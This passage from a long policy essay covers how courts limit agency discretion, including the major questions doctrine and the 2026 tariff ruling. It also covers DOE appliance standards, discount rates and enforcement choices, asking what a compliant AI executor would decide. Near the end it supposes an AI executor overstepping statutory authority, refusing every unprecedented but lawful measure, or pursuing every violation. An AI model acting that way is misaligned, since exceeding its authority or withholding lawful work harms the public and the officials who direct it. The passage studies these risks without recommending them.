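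Most of Goodwin and Holm's cases probably concerned decisions that agencies made while Chevron was still the law, so the drop in win rates may be temporary. If win rates rise over the next few years, the reason may simply be that agencies have become less ambitious. Walker surveyed 128 officials who draft rules and found some support for the idea that agencies interpret statutes more aggressively when they expect Chevron deference. A Treasury lawyer at the January conference said the department now sets out its legal authority at the start of a rule's explanation, though he insisted that it had always aimed to stay within the statute.

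A compliant AI executor would not favor bold readings of a statute. But if its superiors' only instruction were to avoid losing in court, it would choose the most cautious reading, which might mean regulating very little.

Challengers adapt too. Barnett and Walker recall from their time as litigators that companies often didn't sue when they expected the court to defer to the agency. If companies now bring weaker cases because they think they have a chance, agencies could win a larger share of cases while having to defend many more rules.

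*Major Rules in the Courts* found that 79 percent of major rules were never challenged in court. Stiglitz assumes that only about 20 percent of important readings of statutes are never litigated, partly because an old internal review at the Environmental Protection Agency found that 80 percent of its rules had ended in lawsuits. The figures measure different things, since a major rule need not contain a disputed reading. Stiglitz's conclusions hold up well only if the unlitigated share stayed about the same when the doctrine changed. If that share had risen from 25 to 40 percent around 1937, for example, the true effect of that year's shift towards deference could have been anything from a 14-point fall in the win rate to an 11-point rise.

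Even a complete record of wins and losses wouldn't show how many options an agency has. In 27 of the 52 wins that Goodwin and Holm counted, the court chose the best reading itself and the agency's reading matched. An agency that wins this way keeps its rule but generally can't adopt a different reading later. Courts recognised that the agency had discretion in only 16 of the wins. But an agency that loses an argument over one word may still be free to set the numbers and priorities in the rest of its programme.

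## Which decisions are too important to rest on vague words?

Agencies often defend a policy by showing that a broad word in the statute covers it. Under the major questions doctrine, however, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just words that could include that power. Since 2021 the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to stop several very large federal policies. Three justices also relied on it in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which ended tariffs that President Trump had imposed on goods from nearly every country.

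### From cigarettes to student loans

The idea is older than the name. Postell, in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, finds early signs of it in a 1980 ruling on benzene in workplaces and in a 1986 article by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge. Breyer thought that Congress had probably answered the major questions itself and left the minor ones to daily administration. In each of these later cases, the executive claimed a large power under broad words and lost:

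| Case | What the statute said | What the executive claimed |
|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | The FDA regulates "drugs", meaning articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" | Power to regulate tobacco |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021) | Health officials may make rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | A ban on evictions during the pandemic |
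| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | The workplace safety agency promotes "safe and healthful working conditions" | A vaccine mandate covering 84 million people |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | EPA bases limits on the "best system of emission reduction" | Power to move the country's electricity generation away from coal |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | The Education Secretary may "waive or modify" student-aid provisions in a national emergency | Power to cancel $430 billion of student debt |

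Nicotine affects how the body functions, so the definition of a drug favoured the FDA. But the FDA had repeatedly said that it had no power over tobacco, and Congress had dealt with cigarettes in separate laws, including a ban on advertising them on radio and television. The Court concluded that Congress would not have delegated such an important decision "in so cryptic a fashion". Congress explicitly gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

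The power-plant case concerned how EPA sets emission limits for existing plants. EPA identifies the best system for reducing emissions, and the limit reflects what that system can achieve. EPA had previously looked at equipment an individual plant could use. Its Clean Power Plan relied instead on "a shift in the energy generation mix at the grid level", a phrase the Supreme Court (2022) quoted from EPA's later repeal of the plan. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that such a shift could count as a "system" by definition alone. But EPA had used the provision only a handful of times since 1970 and had never claimed so much power under it, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar schemes. According to Postell, the Court finally adopted the name "major questions doctrine" in this opinion.

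In the student-loan case, Roberts read "modify" as covering only modest changes, and cancelling $430 billion of debt went far beyond anything earlier Secretaries had done under the law. The Court rejected the government's argument that the "whole point" of an emergency statute was to give officials discretion for events nobody had foreseen.

### The signs of a major question

In his dissent in the tariff case, Justice Kavanaugh drew four signs from these decisions that an agency may lack clear authority:

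1. The agency has found a large new power in an old statute. The vaccine mandate relied on a provision that Congress had passed decades before the pandemic.
2. Officials had never claimed the power before, or had denied having it, as the FDA had with tobacco.
3. The power lies outside the agency's usual work. The eviction ban came from a public health agency.
4. The wording is obscure or sits in a minor part of the statute. Justice Scalia's phrase for such claims was "elephants in mouseholes".

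Judges have also counted it against an agency when Congress had refused to enact a similar policy, or when the Constitution gives the power in question, such as taxation, to Congress. Justice Gorsuch uses much the same four signs but warns that they are not a complete list. An agency can lose even when one of them favours it.

No set amount of money or number of people makes a question major. The eviction ban involved nearly $50 billion, about a ninth of the student debt. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), decided the same day as the general vaccine mandate case, the Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers. Kavanaugh calls that policy "undoubtedly major", and the statute did not mention vaccines. But the statute let the health department set safety conditions for healthcare facilities, and the department regularly required staff to take precautions. It is reasonable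 to treat hospitals differently from other workplaces, but an official comparing the two policies beforehand might well have expected the Court to treat them the same way.

### Why "regulate" did not include tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. Among other things, the President may "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used these two words to impose tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10 percent on imports from nearly all trading partners. He changed the rates often. Within days he raised one tariff on Chinese goods from 34 to 84 percent and then to 125 percent, bringing the total tariff on most Chinese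 goods to 145 percent.

After small businesses and twelve states sued, the Supreme Court held 6–3 on 20 February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The six justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. IEEPA lists nine things a President may do, including "block", "prohibit" and "regulate", but does not mention tariffs, duties or taxes. Many other federal laws let an agency regulate something, yet the government could not name one in which that word included a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission can regulate the trading of securities but cannot tax it. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

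When Congress lets the President set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits. One trade law allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days, and others require an investigation first. Justice Kagan pointed out that if IEEPA also allowed tariffs, a President could escape all of these limits by declaring a foreign threat. She also combined IEEPA's nine verbs with the eleven kinds of transaction they apply to, which gives 99 permitted actions. A power to tax imports would be the only one that raises revenue. From 1977 to 2024, eight Presidents used other laws whenever they wanted tariffs.

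Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought this settled the case without the major questions doctrine. Jackson added that the congressional committees behind IEEPA had described it as a power to control or freeze foreign property. Roberts, Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the ordinary reading but also relied on the doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this part of Roberts's opinion is not binding precedent because only three justices supported it.

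Roberts thought the doctrine applied with special force because taxation is among Congress's most important powers. To show that the question was major, he also cited the government's own statements to the Court that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and had helped secure trade agreements that could be worth $15 trillion. He compared these figures with the $430 billion at stake in the student-loan case.

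### The dissent on foreign affairs and emergencies

Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, agreed that the tariffs were a major question but thought Congress had clearly authorised them. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 percent tariff on most imports. The government later defended it under an older law that contained the same words about regulating importation, and a specialised appeals court accepted that defence in 1975. Congress reused the words in IEEPA in 1977, so in Kavanaugh's view anyone paying attention would have known that they covered tariffs. The majority replied that one cautious decision by a lower court had not settled what the words meant.

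Kavanaugh also found it strange that a President could ban every import from China under IEEPA but could not impose a one-dollar tariff. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of power because it raises money for the Treasury. This is a good answer if the main concern is Congress's control of revenue, since an import ban raises none. It is less convincing if the concern is how much a President can disrupt trade, because a ban would usually disrupt it more than a tariff.

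Kavanaugh would not have applied the doctrine even if the authorisation was unclear. He argued that the Court had never used it in foreign affairs, where Congress often gives the President broad authority on purpose. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, Congress authorised "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. In 2004 the Court allowed the President to detain enemy fighters under that law, which did not mention detention.

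Gorsuch replied that the Constitution already gave the President some authority over a war by making him commander-in-chief. In the tariff case, the government admitted that the President had no independent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. Gorsuch also doubted that judges could say what counts as foreign affairs. Climate change and the pandemic both crossed borders, and the Court had applied the doctrine to policies on each.

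The government had also asked for an exception for emergency statutes. Kavanaugh didn't propose a separate one, but he thought it natural for an emergency law to let the President act faster than ordinary trade laws do. He noted that an emergency under IEEPA lapses after a year by default, that the President must report to Congress, and that Congress can refuse to fund a policy. The one-year limit is evidently not much of a restraint, however. Roberts answered that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

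### A rule for judges or a description of ordinary speech?

The justices who support the doctrine disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule. He argues that because the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, judges should demand explicit authority before accepting that Congress gave away an extraordinary power, even if the broader reading is more natural. He finds the same principle in old cases about companies and agents. In one from 1780s England, the Company of Cutlers, which had broad power to regulate its members, used one of its by-laws to seize forks that were supposedly badly made. The court held that the company needed Parliament's express permission to take property this way.

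This account fits the tobacco and power-plant cases, where the agency had a strong argument from the text. But it can require judges to reject the reading they think is correct, which is hard to reconcile with their duty since *Loper Bright* to adopt a statute's best reading. Barrett makes a similar objection, asking why judges should get in the way if the Constitution allows Congress to give the executive a power. She thinks a rule favouring an inferior reading goes "beyond interpretation and into policymaking".

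Barrett prefers to see the doctrine as common sense about how people understand instructions. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes them on a two-day trip to an amusement park, with a night in a hotel. Most people would say the babysitter went too far, even if the children loved it. Similarly, a reasonable reader expects Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself and looks for some further clue before concluding that it left one to an agency. Barrett doesn't require the clue to be explicit.

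Gorsuch replies that a trip to an amusement park is obviously fun, and that it seems wrong only because the babysitter is using authority that belongs to somebody else. If one parent had left the children with the other, the same trip might be fine. But Barrett also counts the constitutional relationship between Congress and the executive as part of the context, so the two justices' positions are fairly close. They differ mainly over cases where the most natural reading favours the executive but Congress did not grant the power explicitly.

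Barrett's account depends partly on how Congress behaves, and the evidence is mixed. Many political scientists have argued that legislators like to pass popular goals, such as clean air, and leave agencies to impose the costs. If so, Congress may be least likely to have answered the major questions. Postell responds that Congress has traditionally kept control through budgets, hearings and required procedures. Many older statutes also let one chamber veto an agency's action, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in 1983. Postell concludes that Congress does not simply give major decisions away, but that judges should not assume this about every statute.

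The evidence about budgets and hearings could also support the opposite conclusion, because if Congress kept a close watch on an agency, it presumably expected the agency to decide something important. Postell also accepts that Congress now uses these controls much less than it did when it passed most regulatory statutes.

Critics see the doctrine as judicial policy-making. In her *West Virginia* dissent, Kagan compared it to a "get-out-of-text-free" card, and she believes the Court has used it to block broad powers that Congress meant to grant. The votes on student debt and tariffs partly support the suspicion that politics matters. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson would have upheld President Biden's debt relief and voted against President Trump's tariffs, while Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito did the reverse. But Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett voted against both, and Kavanaugh was in the majority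 that upheld Biden's vaccine requirement for healthcare workers.

### Is the doctrine getting weaker?

Ronald Levin, a law professor and longtime critic of the major questions doctrine, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the tariff decision left the doctrine "more tenuous". Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have ruled differently without it, since he reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Levin also thinks Barrett's support is now "nominal at best", because she describes the doctrine as no more than ordinary interpretation. He doesn't expect the Court to abandon it openly, but thinks it may matter less than it seemed to.

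Levin is probably right about Barrett, and there are clearly not five votes for applying the doctrine to foreign affairs. Support for applying it to domestic policy looks stronger. Kavanaugh wrote that he "fully" remains a strong proponent, and Thomas and Alito joined his opinion. With Roberts and Gorsuch, that makes five justices, even without Barrett, who would still demand clear authorisation for a major domestic rule.

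The tariff case may also encourage new challenges. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) predicts that challengers will use Roberts's reasoning against fees, sanctions and export restrictions, and look for evidence that an agency had never used a power before. The firm describes his refusal to make an exception for emergencies as a holding, but only three justices endorsed it, so lower courts are free to disagree.

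### What administrators lose and keep

The doctrine takes away some of the boldest options and leaves administrators to choose among the rest. Doniger (2023), in *West Virginia, the Inflation Reduction Act, and the Future of Climate Policy*, notes that EPA can still limit power plants' carbon emissions in traditional ways. EPA can no longer base the limit on a national shift away from coal, but it must still decide which technology is the best system for a plant and how strict a limit that technology justifies. A cautious administrator and an ambitious one could give quite different answers.

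The major questions doctrine doesn't affect most regulation. Agencies issue dozens of rules every year that Bull counted as "major rules," but the Supreme Court has rejected only a handful of policies because they lacked clear authority on a major question. A plan for sightseeing flights over the Grand Canyon would matter a great deal to tour companies, but a judge would be very unlikely to call it a question of vast national significance.

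Even when a court rejects a large policy under one statute, the executive may be able to pursue it under another. Kavanaugh predicted that other trade laws might justify most or all of the tariffs, though they would require some extra procedural steps. According to The Regulatory Review, the government had collected more than $200 billion under IEEPA, and the President has since reimposed some tariffs under other statutes. Opponents are challenging those in court too. The other statutes contain more limits, but within them the President still chooses which countries and products to target.

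A compliant AI executor would therefore keep most of the ordinary choices, but it would have to recognise the few claims that are too big for the statute's words. The four signs would only partly help it do this. Kavanaugh thought all four favoured the President in the tariff case. Gorsuch described the signs in almost the same way but found that, for the same statute, three counted against the President. If two experienced judges who both support the doctrine can disagree this much, an AI system cannot expect to get a reliable answer by adding up the signs.

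An order from a superior would not settle whether the action was lawful either. The President personally ordered the tariffs, but only Congress could authorise them. An AI executor told to collect them in 2025 would have had to decide whether Congress had done so, a question on which four appeals court judges and three Supreme Court justices later sided with the President.

AI systems may also meet this problem more often than human officials do. A system that could search every federal statute for ways to carry out its instructions would probably find many powers that nobody had used before, and lack of past use is one sign that a power doesn't exist. The system could avoid overstepping its authority by refusing any large measure without a precedent, but it would then sometimes fail to use authority that Congress had given. In the pandemic, a system that followed this rule would have been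 right not to impose the general vaccine mandate, but it might also have withheld the requirement for healthcare workers, which the Court found lawful.

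## Which choices remain when every legal limit has been obeyed?

An executor that avoids every major question, follows the courts' reading of every word and gives good reasons for what it does may still have decisions to make. The number depends on the statute. Under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, the Department of Energy (DOE) sets efficiency standards for refrigerators, washing machines and other products. The act is a fair test because it is more detailed than many of the statutes that Bull graded. If it still leaves a value choice, looser statutes probably leave larger ones.

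### What Congress fixed

The provision on standards, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, tells DOE to seek the greatest improvement in efficiency that the Energy Secretary finds "technologically feasible and economically justified". A standard is economically justified if its benefits exceed its burdens. In deciding that, the Secretary must consider:

1. the economic impact on manufacturers and consumers
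2. the savings in running costs over the product's life, compared with any rise in its price or upkeep
3. the total energy or water saved
4. any loss of usefulness or performance
5. any loss of competition, as determined by the Attorney General
6. the national need to save energy and water
7. anything else the Secretary considers relevant

Congress added some firm prohibitions. DOE may never weaken an existing standard. It may not adopt a standard that saves no significant amount of energy, or one that opponents prove is likely to drive a feature or size of appliance off the market. It must also follow a timetable that gives the public at least 60 days to comment and usually gives manufacturers three or five years to prepare.

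Each step of the work belongs mainly to one of the five kinds of decision described at the start:

| Step | Kind of decision | What Congress fixed | What DOE decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose products to review | Priorities | A review within six years of the last rule | Which products to review sooner |
| Find out what engineers can achieve | Facts | DOE must determine the largest feasible improvement | How far to trust a new technology |
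| Interpret "economically justified" | Meaning of words | Benefits must exceed burdens | How to compare one possible standard with another, unless a court settles it |
| Decide what saving is "significant" | A number | No standard without a significant saving | How large the saving must be |
| Compare benefits with burdens | Conflicting goals | Seven factors | How much each factor counts |
| Set the level | A number | The most efficient level that is justified | Very little, after the comparison |
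| Enforce the standard | Priorities | A duty to enforce some national standards | Whom to inspect |

Even the factual step involves some judgment. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed DOE's methods in 2022 and found its screening of new technologies conservative enough to exclude some desirable options. They suggested grading each technology's readiness on a scale NASA developed. Engineers could place a new heat pump on that scale, but DOE would still have to choose the grade at which a technology becomes "feasible".

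DOE makes most of the policy decision when it compares benefits with burdens. The level then follows almost automatically.

### Fifteen years of savings

Imagine a standard that adds $500 to the price of an appliance and saves its owner $45 a year for 15 years. The savings add up to $675, but the owner pays the $500 at once and waits years for most of the money. Economists therefore discount future savings, counting a dollar next year as worth a little less than a dollar today. If the appliance saves S dollars a year for n years and the discount rate is r, the savings are worth

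S × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

in today's money. At a rate of 3 percent they are worth about $537, so the standard passes by $37. At 7 percent they are worth about $410, and it fails by $90. The result changes at a rate just above 4 percent.

Both rates have a reasonable justification. The lower one is meant to reflect how people trade spending now against spending later, and the higher one is meant to reflect what the money could have earned in a private investment. Better engineering data wouldn't help DOE decide which comparison matters more, because the appliance costs and saves the same amounts in both calculations.

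The appliance law doesn't mention discounting or set a discount rate, so a very literal reader could compare the full $675 in savings with the $500 in extra cost. The law's only numerical test of economic justification is a presumption in favour of a standard whose extra cost is less than three times the first year's savings. For this appliance that limit would be $135, so the presumption doesn't apply, but Congress forbade DOE to count that against the standard.

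### White House guidance on the rate

In Circular A-4, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to analyse regulations. The 2003 version used discount rates of 7 percent for effects on investment and 3 percent for effects on consumption. In November 2023 the Biden administration lowered the rate to 2 percent, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. At that rate the savings in the example are worth $578. The single default did not come straight from the evidence either. Xie reports in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that OMB had proposed 1.7 percent in April.

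President Trump then revoked the 2023 version of the circular and brought back the 2003 one, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program*, a request for comments on the department's methods, cites the 2003 circular and explains that the department presents total benefits and costs at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. Readers can then see how much the rate matters, but the Secretary still has to choose which set of figures to act on when the two support different decisions.

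Two other White House documents contain discount rates, but neither specifies when a DOE standard is economically justified. In March, OMB (2026) issued new rates for some federal spending decisions and specified that they "do not apply to regulatory analysis". The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) uses 7 percent in its database of regulatory costs and savings. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* explains that OIRA would record an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins in 2026 as its 2024 equivalent, $175 million, which keeps the accounts consistent.

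So an AI executor that followed the law and the guidance perfectly would produce two answers, one in favour of the standard and one against. Because Congress passed the law to save energy, the order to seek the "maximum improvement" gives the executor some reason to choose the rate that permits the stricter standard. But the order doesn't settle the choice, because DOE may choose the maximum only from among standards that are economically justified, and this one is justified under only one of the two rates.

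A court would probably accept either rate if DOE defended it well, but judges sometimes send appliance standards back. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered DOE to reconsider its 2024 rule for ovens, stoves and cooktops (Farah 2026, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*).

### Must each step pay for itself?

DOE usually has several possible standards to compare. Suppose that it is also considering two weaker ones for the same appliance:

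| Standard | Added price | Saved per year | Value of savings at 3% | Value of savings at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $50 | $20 | $239 | $182 |
| Middle | $300 | $35 | $418 | $319 |
| Strong | $500 | $45 | $537 | $410 |

DOE could choose any of the three standards for the same appliance with the same costs, depending on its method and discount rate. If it starts with the strong standard and moves down until the savings exceed the added price, it chooses the strong standard at 3 percent and the middle one at 7 percent. If it starts with the weak standard and moves up only while each step is worth its extra cost, it chooses the weak standard at either rate, because going from weak to middle adds $250 to the price but only $179 to the savings, even at 3 percent.

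In July 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) proposed a rule, *Energy Conservation Program* (2026), that would require a comparison between possible standards, which DOE calls a "walk up" approach. The rule would also make the procedure binding on DOE when it considers stricter standards. *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards* (Tamborrino, 2026) reported that the proposal would revive a rule from the first Trump administration that the Biden administration had reversed. The statute's criteria stayed the same through these changes.

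DOE argues that its changes reflect the best reading of the law under *Loper Bright*. How to compare standards does seem to be partly a question of what the statute means, which a court could settle permanently. Congress told DOE to determine whether "the benefits of the standard exceed its burdens", which suggests judging each standard as a whole, starting with the most efficient, and adopting the first that passes. DOE could reply that nobody would ordinarily call a purchase justified if the last $200 spent saved only $119. That is sound economics, but judging each standard as a whole seems closer to the words Congress used. If a court agreed, DOE could no longer choose how to compare standards, but it could still choose the discount rate.

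The proposal also contains a number that DOE chose itself. Congress required a "significant" saving without saying how large. DOE would set the threshold at a reduction of at least 10 percent over 30 years, according to *July '26 at-a-glance … energy* (2026), a newsletter from NAFEM, a trade association of food-equipment makers. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Savings threshold would have blocked 100 billion bill savings* estimates that this threshold would have blocked past standards that cut running costs by about $100 billion. The group, which campaigns for stricter standards, leaves higher purchase prices out of its figure but maintains that the savings are much larger than the price increases. It discounted the savings at 3 percent, and a 7 percent rate would make the total smaller.

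Walton (2026) reports in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes* that manufacturers expect the changes to make DOE more predictable, while efficiency advocates expect them to waste possible energy savings. DOE's announcement, *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), presents consumer choice and lower costs as the aims. Price and performance are both among the seven factors Congress listed, so DOE may give them weight. But energy savings are also on the list, and an administration that put them first could defend its decision with the same seven factors.

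### Who gains and who pays

An average can hide large differences between households. Suppose half the owners use the appliance heavily and save $67.50 a year, while the other half use it little and save $22.50. The average is still $45. At a 3 percent discount rate, each heavy user gains about $306 over the appliance's life and each light user loses about $231. The standard passes because total gains exceed total losses, but the people who lose may be pensioners living alone.

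Cost-benefit analysis traditionally ignores who gains and who loses from a rule. In *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, Lienke (2023) describes the usual defence that agencies should make the country as rich as possible overall and let Congress correct any unfairness through taxes and benefits. Lienke objects that this makes no sense for rules that decide who qualifies for healthcare, housing or food assistance, because those rules are part of the benefits system meant to correct the unfairness.

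The traditional defence applies better to an appliance standard, which is not a rule of that kind. But the defence still depends on Congress actually compensating the light users, and an executor cannot make Congress do that. The executor could instead give more weight to a dollar lost by a poorer household than to a dollar gained by a richer one. If all the light users were poor and their losses counted for a third more, the standard in the example would fail even at 3 percent.

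Until it was revoked, the 2023 circular recommended this sort of weighting as an option. DOE has sometimes used the seventh factor to consider effects on low-income older people and small manufacturers. Congress neither required nor prohibited this. An executor that counted every dollar equally would also be making a choice about fairness, even if the calculation looked more neutral.

### Harms that are hard to count

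A comparison of prices and energy bills can miss some drawbacks of a new standard. In its request for comments, the Department of Energy (DOE) gives the example of a washing machine that cleans less well because of the standard. Its owner might wash clothes twice, use a hotter setting or buy a more expensive detergent, and lose some of the expected savings. DOE must consider performance, but it still has to estimate how often this would happen and how much people would mind.

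Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the efficient machine performs badly enough to cost its owner $400 in wasted time and extra washing. The expected cost is $40, more than the $37 margin by which the standard passes at 3 percent. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected cost is $20 and the standard still passes. When the evidence can't distinguish between those odds, the executor has to decide whether to wait for better data, and a long wait means more years of higher energy bills.

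Congress barred DOE from adopting a standard if opponents show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) that a feature people can now buy will probably disappear. Congress set no such threshold of proof for a smaller loss of performance, so the Secretary has to decide how much weight to give a poorly supported estimate of that loss.

DOE must also explain why people don't already buy the efficient model if it would save them money. Buyers may have noticed drawbacks that the calculation omits, in which case some of the predicted benefit is illusory. Or they may pay little attention to running costs, or lack information about them, in which case a standard would help. DOE acknowledges that research on this has reached varying conclusions. The National Academies recommended that DOE set a standard only where there is a significant market failure or irrational buying. Congress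 did not write this condition into the law, so adopting it would make standards harder to justify than the text alone does.

DOE must also decide whether to count pollution. The National Academies advised it to put a monetary value on all meaningful changes in emissions, but DOE proposes to stop considering emissions when it decides whether a standard is economically justified. If each efficient appliance in the example prevented $100 of pollution damage in today's money, the strong standard would pass at 7 percent, with $510 in benefits against $500 in costs. Emissions are not among the first six factors, and the seventh leaves other considerations to the Secretary, so there is a good argument that DOE may include them or leave them out.

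### Looser and tighter statutes

The appliance law at least settles the general aim. If Congress had told the Department of Energy (DOE) only to regulate appliances "in the public interest", DOE would first have to choose an aim. It might want lower bills, less pollution, cheaper appliances or a more reliable electricity supply, and each could lead to a different standard. Courts would expect the aim to fit the statute's purposes, and they would probably not let DOE ignore costs. DOE cites a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court thought it irrational to ignore costs even under the words "appropriate and necessary". But DOE would not have to seek the maximum improvement and could weaken old standards, so in the example it could choose any of the three levels, or none.

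Congress can also leave almost nothing to decide. In the same part of the U.S. Code, it set the efficiency of certain external power supplies, the adapters that connect devices to the mains. For an adapter with an output of W watts, between 1 and 51, the minimum efficiency is

0.09 × ln(W) + 0.5

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 10-watt adapter must therefore be about 71 percent efficient, and an official who hates regulation will get the same answer as one who loves it. A benefit formula works in the same way: after the 11 percent rise in Social Security, a pensioner receiving $200 a month was due $222.

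Formulas become outdated, though. Congress told the Department of Energy (DOE) to decide by 2011, and again by 2021, whether to amend the standard for power supplies, which required the kind of judgment that the formula had made unnecessary. Even while a formula stays in force, somebody has to decide which power supplies to test.

### Choosing which violations to pursue

Courts give agencies especially wide freedom over enforcement, the last item in the table. The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to take action because it had never approved the drugs for that use. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce.

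The Court reasoned that an agency has to consider whether somebody broke the law, whether the agency would win the case, whether the case fits its wider policies and whether its staff would be more useful elsewhere. The agency is usually better placed than a judge to weigh these questions. An agency that declines to act also generally isn't coercing anyone, so a court has less reason to protect people from it. The Court compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges, which has traditionally belonged to the executive.

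A challenger can overcome the presumption by showing that Congress gave the agency guidelines for enforcement. The Court left open what judges should do if an agency deliberately enforced so little that it abandoned its duties.

In the appliance law, Congress wrote that the Secretary "shall enforce" the base national standard for furnaces, central air conditioners and heat pumps when DOE also sets regional standards for them. That wording would help a challenger if DOE stopped enforcing altogether. But Congress didn't specify how many models to test, and it told DOE to rely as far as practicable on certification programmes run by trade associations, so DOE could comply with a small or large staff of inspectors.

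### If an AI system could pursue them all

An agency with few inspectors cannot pursue most violations. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could remove this limit by detecting every violation and starting a case against each offender. He imagines a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and sends immigration officers millions of instructions, which they carry out without setting any priorities. Similar systems could enforce tax law, workplace safety rules or speed limits. An agency that could pursue every violation would need a reason other than limited staff to ignore some of them.

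The Constitution requires the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Rozenshtein expects a President to argue that this clause permits, and perhaps even demands, total enforcement once there are enough resources. But Congress often set harsh penalties assuming that officials would concentrate on serious cases. A system that punished every trivial breach as well would make the law as a whole more severe than Congress intended, without any change to its text.

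Suppose Congress sets a $500 fine at a time when officials catch one violation in fifty, so each violation costs the violator $10 on average. If an AI system catches every violation, each one costs $500, fifty times as much.

Total punishment might not rise fiftyfold, because people who know they will be caught are more likely to obey. If a rule against knowingly selling inefficient furnaces were always enforced, it might lead to very few fines. Rozenshtein's argument is stronger for rules that people break by accident, such as a filing deadline or a complicated labelling requirement. Fear of a fine doesn't prevent every honest mistake, and before AI most of those mistakes would have gone unpunished.

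Someone who sees full enforcement as fidelity to the law could reasonably argue that Congress prohibited the conduct and wrote no exception for minor offenders. Officials who choose their cases can spare friends, pursue enemies, or nullify a law they dislike by never enforcing it. Rozenshtein accepts that an automated system might treat identical violations alike and make fewer mistakes than people, which could satisfy the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process. If the results were too harsh, voters would notice and could ask Congress to reduce the penalties.

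This is a good argument against favouritism, but it doesn't show that an agency must punish every violation. An executor could treat people equally by sending every first offender a warning, if the statute allowed it. Scarcity also wasn't the only reason for the decision in *Chaney*. An agency with unlimited staff would still have to judge whether it would win a case and whether bringing it would serve the statute's purposes. The argument that inaction coerces nobody doesn't support acting against every violator either.

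Some laws also allow leniency. The Department of Energy may exempt a manufacturer with annual revenue of no more than $8 million from an appliance standard for up to two years if it finds that refusing would probably reduce competition. An AI system that refused every application to enforce the standard fully would ignore a power that Congress deliberately gave the department.

The fidelity view is most convincing where Congress has written "shall" and attached a fixed penalty to a clearly defined act. The word "may" permits an agency to act without requiring it to do so every time. Even a strict duty wouldn't settle how hard to look for violations. A system could wait for complaints, test a sample of appliances or monitor the electricity use of every home, and Congress may never have considered the last because no agency could have done it.

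A compliant AI executor would also be making a policy choice if it kept the old level of enforcement. To keep punishing only one violation in fifty, it would have to deliberately ignore the other forty-nine and find a fair way to choose which one to punish. Human inspectors never had to justify that ratio, because it depended on how many inspectors Congress had paid for.

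## Whose instructions fill the gaps inside the executive branch?

An executor can ask its superiors instead of picking a discount rate or an enforcement level by itself. In economics, a principal is a person or institution that an agent acts for. A compliant AI executor in a federal agency would have at least four principals: Congress, which it can consult only through the enacted text; the courts that interpret that text; the official whom the statute names; and the President.

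Suppose an AI system prepares EPA's limit for a pollutant in outdoor air. Under the Clean Air Act, EPA's Administrator must set a limit that is "requisite to protect the public health", and the Supreme Court has held that EPA can't consider cost. After studying the evidence, the Administrator chooses 8 micrograms per cubic metre. The President wants 10 because 8 would be expensive for industry, and the Attorney General writes an opinion that the Act allows EPA to consider cost.

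The Supreme Court has ruled on cost and the Attorney General can't overrule it, so the expense to industry is not a lawful reason for choosing 10. But suppose the President drops that argument and favors 10 because he thinks the evidence of harm below it is weak. If a court would uphold either number, the statute and the case law don't determine which one the system should use, and its two superiors disagree.

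### When Congress names an official

Congress usually gives a power to the head of an agency, without specifying which office inside the agency should use it. Congress also gives many powers directly to the President (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The emergency law behind the 2025 tariffs, for example, gives power to the President.

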